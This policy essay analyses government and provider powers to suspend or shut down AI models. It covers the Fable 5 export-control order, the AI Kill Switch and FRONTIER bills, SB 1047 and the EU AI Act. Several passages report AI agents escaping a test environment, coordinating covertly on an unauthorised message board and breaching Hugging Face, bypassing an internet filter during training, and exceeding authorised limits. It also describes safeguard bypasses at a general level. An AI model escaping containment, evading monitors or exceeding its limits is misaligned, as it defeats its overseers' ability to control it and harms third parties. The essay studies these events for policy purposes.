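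A provider can block a whole country fairly easily, because internet and billing addresses usually show where a customer is. They don't show citizenship, and ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, points out that a provider can't sort users by citizenship without knowing who each one is. From these addresses, Anthropic can't tell a Canadian in Seattle from an American colleague, and an American on holiday in Rome looks foreign.

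To comply selectively, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence from each individual subscriber and a way to stop account sharing. Checking business customers would have been harder, because Anthropic doesn't know who uses their tools. A firm that sells a code-review tool, for example, would have had to check every user's nationality and attach the result to each request. According to the National Law Review, companies had also built the models into internal tools, autonomous agents and software that chooses a model automatically. If an agent works overnight for a team of ten engineers, two of them foreign, it isn't obvious whose nationality counts. On Bedrock, where Anthropic receives no prompts or logs, Amazon would have had to do the checking.

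Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Checking even 100 million of them within 90 minutes would have meant checking about 18,500 a second. The alternative was to get licences to keep serving foreigners, but Steptoe, a law firm, notes that Anthropic would have needed them for every foreign national affected.

None of the measures Anthropic announced on 30 June would let it sort the public by nationality. Its programmes for security professionals and scientists approve users for particular kinds of work, and the government could approve organisations for Mythos 5 because there were so few. Unless Anthropic has since built a nationality check, a second order with the same wording would probably cut off everyone again. A check would make such an order more precise, but Anthropic would have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people who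 have done nothing wrong.

The order was imprecise even before Anthropic applied it to everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of the regulations Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Axios reports that Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. The order therefore added little to the restrictions on those countries and mostly affected allies, foreigners living in the United States and, in practice, Americans.

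Nationality was also a poor proxy for danger. The order did not stop Anthropic from serving American criminals, who could use the bypass as well as anyone else. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government uses blunt remedies for security problems in AI models because it has no proportionate ones. A narrower measure was probably possible. Anthropic could already send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so while it repaired the safeguards, it might have sent all programming requests there and kept Fable 5 running for everything else.

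### How strong the evidence was

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave the fullest early account in public statements that Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a bypass that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only when Anthropic refused. An Anthropic source told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier warning that the government saw Fable 5 as a threat.

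Fortune (2026) relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. That would have been a good reason to act within hours, but the report relies on unnamed sources.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that, when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

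Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan also recount a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The bypass may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause. An official told Axios, more neutrally, that Anthropic was singled out because no other company's model had gone beyond the level set by Mythos.

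In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that no one had shown it a bypass that led to harm. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no provider can make a model immune to bypasses. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

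Anthropic later tested other models on the software flaws that Fable 5 had found, as described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that many less capable models found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. If this is right, attackers could still use other models to do everything described in Amazon's report after Fable 5 went offline. Nobody could have withdrawn Kimi K2.7 from them, because it is an open-weight model.

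This is Anthropic's own finding, and the company had a strong interest in its being true, but it has some outside support. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government, since Kessler had named CAISI when asked who assesses such risks, but only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view is public.

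Even if weaker models can find the same simple flaws, that doesn't show whether a skilled attacker could have used the bypass to get something more dangerous out of Fable 5. Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models matters more, and it is harder for outsiders to check.

### Amazon's several roles

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic by the time it reported the bypass. It was also one of Anthropic's main suppliers, because Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's AI chips, as The Decoder notes. Amazon sold Fable 5 too, and announced it for Bedrock on the AWS news blog the day the model came out (Yun, 2026). It had been among the first companies to use Mythos to look for flaws in its own software. After the order, Amazon helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

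Amazon's motives are unclear. Its warning is more credible because it owns part of the company and loses money when that company has to withdraw its best product. But Amazon also sells cloud services to governments, which gives it a reason to help them. According to Fortune, an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its views on the model. Amazon's spokesperson would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. It is unclear whether he expected the government to act against only one of them.

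Amazon may not have been decisive. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

The episode shows how quickly a provider's report can become a suspension. Amazon's report reached the top of the government by telephone, and Anthropic's customers lost the model about a day later. If officials checked the report, they did so within that time and without giving Anthropic written evidence to answer. A mistaken report under Egan and Heim's scheme would do little harm only if officials investigated before acting.

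### Whether a model's answer is an export

In June BIS still generally treated renting out computing power as a service outside export controls. A Fable 5 user gets even less access than someone who rents a chip, because the user only sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the weights or the source code.

This matters most for foreigners inside the United States, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access alone is not a release. The government could reply that access to a model amounts to release because distillation lets users extract the model's abilities from its answers. The essay's counterexample is object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though skilled people can laboriously reconstruct the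 source code from it.

Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible, though uncertain. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of the model's answers, such as instructions for building cyberattack tools, might qualify. On this theory, BIS could control dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all answers, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones, a point the two sides disputed.

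The legal case is clearest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that cutting them off could keep some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards from doing so. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that an executive order on AI from early June supplied no legal basis for the directive and expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models.

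Courts and Congress had little time to respond. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the legal basis, the technical evidence and the criteria for restoring access, and asked who in the administration would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. A week later Commerce lifted the controls. A suspension that ends within three weeks will often be over before a judge can rule on it, so its reversibility also protects it from review.

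### What customers lost, and where they went

If one million people would have used Fable 5 on an average day, the 18 full days offline amounted to 18 million user-days of lost access. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most of these people could use Opus 4.8 instead, which was slightly worse for everyday questions and had a larger disadvantage in difficult programming.

Spending data suggest that many businesses didn't depend on Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison reports figures from Ramp, a payment-card company with billing data from 70,000 firms. In July, after Fable 5 returned, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of these firms' spending on Anthropic models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%. Fable 5 ranked third, which Willison attributes to its price, though the shutdown may also have put off some customers.

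Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. The law firm Spencer Fane explains the lack of remedy in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Service agreements typically give customers credits for a short outage and may let them leave after a very long one, but the 18-day outage fell between the two. The firm recommends clauses that specifically cover government suspensions and require the provider to help customers move to another model.

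Security teams arguably lost the most. Mythos 5 went offline with Fable 5, so even the selected defenders had no access to it for two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives, led by Alex Stamos, called the threat overstated in an open letter and complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, took the other side and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning.

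Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 without changing provider, or to GPT-5.5, which cost half as much per unit of text as Fable 5, according to The Next Web. A week into the shutdown, The AI Daily Brief described software developers combining several models to get close to Fable 5's performance at an acceptable price. Some tried Chinese open-weight models. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that MiniMax M3 became the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Kilo sells access to M3, and its ranking doesn't show how many of those users had come from Fable 5. A shift from Fable 5 to open-weight models is still plausible, and it would work against the order's purpose, because no provider monitors an open-weight model that users run themselves.

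Competitors also used the shutdown in their advertising. Lawfare notes that the Japanese company Sakana AI offered its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare also expects the lost trust of users abroad to be hard to regain.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington the weekend after the order, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. In the end, Anthropic took the more modest step of adding the classifier that blocks nearly all uses of the reported technique, and Lutnick announced that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

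Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned. The new classifier raised more false alarms, and users complained within days that coding tasks went to the weaker model more often. Anthropic did not announce a substantial relaxation of its cybersecurity safeguards until September, with Fable 5.1, so the added restrictions lasted much longer than the shutdown.

Subscribers got some compensation for the lost time. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in paid plans until 22 June, but the order ended that offer after three days. Anthropic included the model again from 1 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance, and Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way* reports that the company later moved the end date from 7 to 12 July. This gave subscribers slightly more days than they had lost, but it did not help developers with deadlines in June.

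Access to Mythos 5 remained narrow after the controls ended. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that roughly 100 US organisations were approved to use it. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for other American partners and all foreign ones. The government therefore kept a say in who could use the model even after the formal restriction was lifted.

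In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement is more detailed. For models that considerably advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them with testing. It will also notify them of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and provide computing power for government tests and research. Some of this continues nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order.

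Lutnick also reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The precise terms of the commitments are secret, so a customer can't judge how likely another shutdown is.

Perez sees value in how the government restored access in stages, based on evidence, an approach that existing rules on stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect. That is a fair point about the sequence, but Anthropic had to learn the conditions by negotiating while its product was offline. This left it in a weak position to refuse commitments that had little to do with the bypass. Procedures for emergency orders could set the conditions for restoring access in advance.

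Other companies changed their behaviour too. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at the government's request, although it said such a process should not become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release. Other developers will remember that Commerce sent Anthropic a letter, even though Commerce can withdraw such a letter in a day.

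### A scale for judging bypasses

Part of the dispute arose because there is no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. On 30 June Anthropic proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. Each bypass would get a score on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
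|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The bypass considerably speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

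By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. The government would presumably have scored both higher, so the two would still have disagreed under a common scale. But the scale would have made their disagreement easier to test, because someone could have run weaker models on the same software before the shutdown instead of during it.

As proposed, the scale is mainly a guide for providers. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the worst bypasses, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Anthropic doesn't say how to combine the scale's four scores, or what total would justify restricting or suspending a model. The companies drafting the scale would lose money from suspensions, which is a reason for someone else to set that threshold.

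The capability score also depends on what else is available. A bypass that unlocks a rare skill today would score lower once an open-weight model has the same skill. A government that used the scale would therefore have to rescore the bypass during a suspension.

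## Bills and powers to slow, suspend or shut down a model

The Commerce Department used an export-licensing letter to take Fable 5 offline in June because Congress had never written a procedure for emergencies involving AI models. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require large model providers to keep the ability to limit or stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) complained that the government's only options in June were doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects.

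Under the bill, the developer would carry out any order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency. Despite the bill's name, the government would therefore have no switch of its own. The precision of an order would depend on what the developer had already built and what officials asked for.

### Which companies would need a switch

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for 50 million hours on an H100 chip. At 40% utilisation, the number of operations is

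$$\frac{10^{8}}{2} \times 3{,}600 \times 0.989 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40 \approx 7 \times 10^{25}$$

This is slightly below the $10^{26}$ operations in the 2023 executive order. If the price fell to $1, the same money would pay for $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so the threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. That keeps smaller developers out, but a model of a given size may also drop out of the bill's coverage without becoming less dangerous. It is also unclear whether "developed" includes the experiments around the main training run. These can bring total computing use to four times that of the final run, so if they count, a model whose final run cost only $25 million might qualify.

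The company must also offer the system to others through an API or a hosted service, and the company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this revenue test excludes most new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so if "such technology" means that particular model, Anthropic would not have had to keep a switch for it until 2027 at the earliest. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's covered models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could settle this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

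The "AI Kill Switch" bill would mostly not apply to open-weight models. In an August interview reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said the bill as written would not affect them. It could still require a company that earned enough from hosting such a model to be able to stop its own copy.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

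- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm. The fourth could cover many ordinary failures. Lieu describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a problem with login details. Deleting the database was not its operator's goal, so the deletion could count as a loss of control if the agent ran on a covered model. The provider would then have 15 days to report it, and the Secretary could issue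 an order.

The trigger is also narrow because it requires an incident to have already happened. The Secretary could not act on convincing evidence that one was about to. The list also does not clearly include misuse by people. If a criminal persuades a model to write an exploit and it does exactly as asked, the government would have to argue that the criminal's goal counts as one the developer did not intend.

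### From one account to a full shutdown

A covered company would have to be able to suspend one account, user or pattern of use, end all users' access, stop inference, and shut the system down completely. When CISA writes the detailed rules, it would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model's answers, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

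Suspending one customer's account disrupts far less use than shutting down the whole model. Suppose a model has 100 million daily users, and an incident involves agents running in the account of a company with 1,000 staff. Suspending that account for a week loses 7,000 user-days. Shutting the model down for everyone loses about 4.2 million user-days in the first hour, almost 600 times as many.

The bill's text is looser than Lieu's description of the response as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only if nothing less will do. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the Secretary need not try a milder step first or explain why it would fail. The Secretary must weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill does not repeat this requirement for orders. A short amendment could add both requirements.

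After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (records of what the system did), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights helps investigators and keeps the shutdown reversible, because a company that deleted them would have to train the model again.

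Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns about $110 million a day and could pay, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order. Worryingly, a "technical defect" that breaks the rules doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, which might exempt a shutdown mechanism that fails in an emergency because of a software bug.

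### Getting an order lifted

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. If the company found proof on the third day that the officials' evidence was wrong, it would no longer have a right to reconsideration and would have to rely on the court or the Secretary's goodwill. Its customers would have no right to petition the Secretary.

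An order would have no expiry date and would not have to state what the company must do to have it lifted. The Secretary could end a shutdown in minutes, but would never have to justify keeping it in place.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a rival House bill, is much better on this point. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Every order would state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them. At a hearing, the government would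 have to justify the order.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets the Secretary limit an order to particular people, uses or channels of access. For example, an order could suspend use of a model through the API to build exploits, without affecting its other uses. The risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is a higher threshold than in Lieu's bill. The government could still act on an impending risk, without waiting for an incident.

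The FRONTIER Act would also be the only legal route for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Lieu's bill has no clause ruling out other routes, so under it the Commerce Department could still avoid the new procedure by sending another export letter.

### Testing the bill on the Hugging Face breach

The sponsors introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well its models could hack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model escaped the test environment, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials and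 a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's systems.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Lieu wrote that the model broke in to get the test answers, but METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to find out how the scoring software worked.

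It is doubtful that the bill would have applied to this breach, although its sponsors announced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that it "addresses the problems caused by" the breach and the Fable 5 episode. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to this exclusion and to the requirement that a company offer the system to third parties, which OpenAI had not done with the second model. Anadolu Agency also thinks the breach might not have triggered the bill.

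The government could reasonably argue that the exclusion stopped protecting OpenAI when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was a single test. The argument about the unreleased model is harder to answer, although the government could still have issued an order about GPT-5.6 Sol.

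It makes sense to exclude tests, because developers deliberately try to provoke models into resisting a shutdown or hiding what they are doing. If every such result were a reportable incident, careful companies would have more to report than careless ones, and some would test less. An exclusion that covered only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would prevent this just as well. As written, the exclusion may exempt the incidents that Lieu cites as reasons to hurry. He told CNBC in August that advanced models were already hacking other companies, but the cases at Anthropic and Meta that followed OpenAI's also happened during tests.

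Even if the bill had applied, an order would have come too late. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. Nobody could have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents during the attack, because nobody knew whose they were. Cutting off customers' access to GPT-5.6 Sol would not have helped either, since the agents were running inside OpenAI. The test lacked monitoring that would detect the escape and automatically stop the run. CISA might be able to require such monitoring for released models, but the bill itself requires only the ability to stop a system.

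### A second switch at the data centre

Lieu's bill mentions cloud computing only in reference to its price. Under the bill, a company that rents chips to a model provider has no duty to identify, report or cut off that provider. If OpenAI defied an order, the government could fine it and go to court, but the bill would not let the Secretary order OpenAI's cloud provider to close its account.

A cloud company that hosts someone else's model would appear to be a covered company, and would need its own switch, if it earned enough. AWS, for example, earns money by offering Claude models through Bedrock. The same goes for a large software firm whose product incorporates a covered model, although it could stop only its own service. It is unclear from the text how one order would reach all these companies. The Secretary may order "the covered entity at issue" to act, so stopping a model everywhere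 might take a separate order for each host.

The FRONTIER Act goes slightly further, because its orders would also bind anyone who knows about them and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer. This would probably include a cloud provider that kept renting out chips for a training run after learning that the government had suspended the run.

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have placed explicit duties on operators of very large computing clusters, including cloud providers. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, much as in Egan and Heim's scheme, and ask whether it intended to train one. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run its models. Developers would have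 had to be able to stop both the training and the use of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

A switch at the data centre works even if the developer refuses to cooperate or has lost control of its own systems. It also works whether the model is on sale, in training or being tested. It would have been a reasonable backup in July if OpenAI had known what was happening but failed to stop the agents itself.

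Shutdown by the cloud provider is also much less precise, because the provider generally can't stop one of a customer's models and leave the rest running. If a developer used the same rented cluster to test a new model and to serve an old one to hospitals, shutting down the cluster would cut off the hospitals too. Shutdown by the cloud provider is therefore suitable as a last resort, after the developer has failed to carry out a narrower order.

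SB 1047 would also have missed some clusters large enough for a $10^{26}$ run, because it used the same cluster threshold as the 2023 executive order, $10^{20}$ operations per second.

### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of fines at the highest rate in Lieu's bill.

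The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue". If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This resembles the negotiations in June, when Anthropic promised new safeguards and cooperation to get its model back online. Here, however, the provider could keep its product online while it negotiated. The procedure is better suited to a persistent weakness in a model than to an attack in progress.

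A European order would also be easier to carry out than the June order, because it would depend on customers' location rather than their citizenship. Customers in Chicago or Tokyo could keep using the model as before.

The power would have helped little in the Hugging Face case, because the Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. It applies to the company that supplies the model and doesn't separately require the data centre's owner to shut the model down. A recall also couldn't reach downloaded copies of open-weight models.

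| Law or bill | Who must be able to stop the model, or can receive an order | Does it reach training or internal use? | When does an order end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Companies that offer large models to others | Not clearly, and it excludes structured testing | No fixed date |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers, and others who knowingly act with them | Yes | After 45 or 90 days, unless renewed |
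| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers and operators of large clusters | Yes | It created no new type of emergency order |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Companies that supply general-purpose models | Generally not before a model reaches the market | No fixed date |

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times after the breach, which gives some evidence of what suspending training would involve. Most of that work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. An agent's attempts can include running commands and visiting websites, so a model can do damage during training.

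| Announced or reported in 2026 | What stopped | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Until it met them |
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare the latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August |
| By 25 September | One training run, then most other work in which the most capable models use tools | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |

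The August pauses covered only training and internal work, so customers could keep using the models they already had. OpenAI continued to prepare Astra for release and began supplying it to selected organisations on 3 September, six days after the largest run restarted.

Stopping a training run does less harm than stopping a service, because developers save copies of the weights during training and can continue from the latest one. The main losses are time and the use of the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 32,500 H100s idle for two weeks costs about $22 million, and a company can often give them other work. A competitor may gain two weeks, but no hospital or bank loses a tool it relies on. Suspending training therefore seems more reversible than suspending a released model, but Lieu's bill covers training least clearly.

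The September pause was broader. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Read literally, "inference with tool-use" could include customers' agents as well as OpenAI's own, but the press reported a pause in training.

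The pause didn't cover less capable models or, it seems, work in which a model couldn't act on other computers. It is a good example of a graduated restriction, because OpenAI stopped the activity that had caused the trouble. It is also evidence that restarting a run safely is harder than just restarting it, because the safeguards OpenAI had added over the summer didn't prevent the September escape, which came only 23 days after it resumed its largest run.

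OpenAI decided what each pause covered and when it ended, and outsiders had to rely on the company's account of what had stopped. Under the FRONTIER Act, the conditions for lifting an order would give someone other than the developer a say in the restart, and licensed inspectors would have access to the developer's records.

Later in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding a model back before release is the easiest restriction to reverse, since nobody depends on the model yet.

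### Would a kill switch help?

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* argues against the bill, mainly by quoting Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and more likely that officials would misuse it. The timeline of the Hugging Face breach supports him on speed. His warning about misuse is also plausible, because the bill combines a very broad definition of an incident with orders that never expire. He also raises free-speech concerns, because an official who can switch off a widely used source of information can use that power against opponents. According to Reason, Congress dropped a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because of similar concerns.

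Thierer also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety, which he calls a "false baseline of safety". This may happen, but companies that sell to banks and hospitals would still lose customers if their agents ran out of control. He adds that American rules don't bind Chinese developers, and he compares the bill with the approvals that held back commercial drones in the United States. The comparison is weak because the bill requires no approval before a company trains or releases a model. The competitive disadvantage for American companies would come mostly from customers' fear of a sudden shutdown.

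Lieu replies that the bill would not slow model development. He compares it to crash testing for cars, which is also a poor comparison, since the bill requires no safety test before release. His comparison to recalls of cars with serious defects is better. Supporters also argue that reliable ways to slow or stop a model would let companies use agents for riskier work and win customers who would otherwise hesitate. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. This is evidence that voters support the companies' duty, but not necessarily the government's power to order a shutdown.

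The bill's requirement that a company build and maintain controls for single accounts, single capabilities and whole models costs little compared with a covered company's revenue, and it makes a narrow response possible no matter who orders it. The bill's power to issue orders is riskier in its current form. It would be much safer with the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates and conditions for lifting an order, and it would have to cover internal use to deal with a breach like the one in July.

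### The bill's prospects in December 2026

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Moran will co-chair a new cross-party group on AI safety.

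The idea therefore has better prospects than this text. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, lists a kill switch among the proposals before Congress but reports no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain, since President Trump could veto it. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, its Republican co-author. The changes reported so far concern state laws, incident reports and audits, and the two bills still give different departments the power to stop a model.

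## When providers cut off a customer: Microsoft in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

The bills before Congress would give officials a procedure for making a provider stop a model. Providers can already stop serving a customer, because their contracts let them suspend services. Microsoft did so twice in 2025, and reportedly a third time. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool.

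Microsoft's customers mostly lost email and storage, along with some AI services. But providers cut off AI services in the same way, by disabling an account or subscription, so the cases help show what happens when a provider acts against one customer who can go elsewhere. The Fable 5 shutdown left that question open.

### What Microsoft could confirm but not discover

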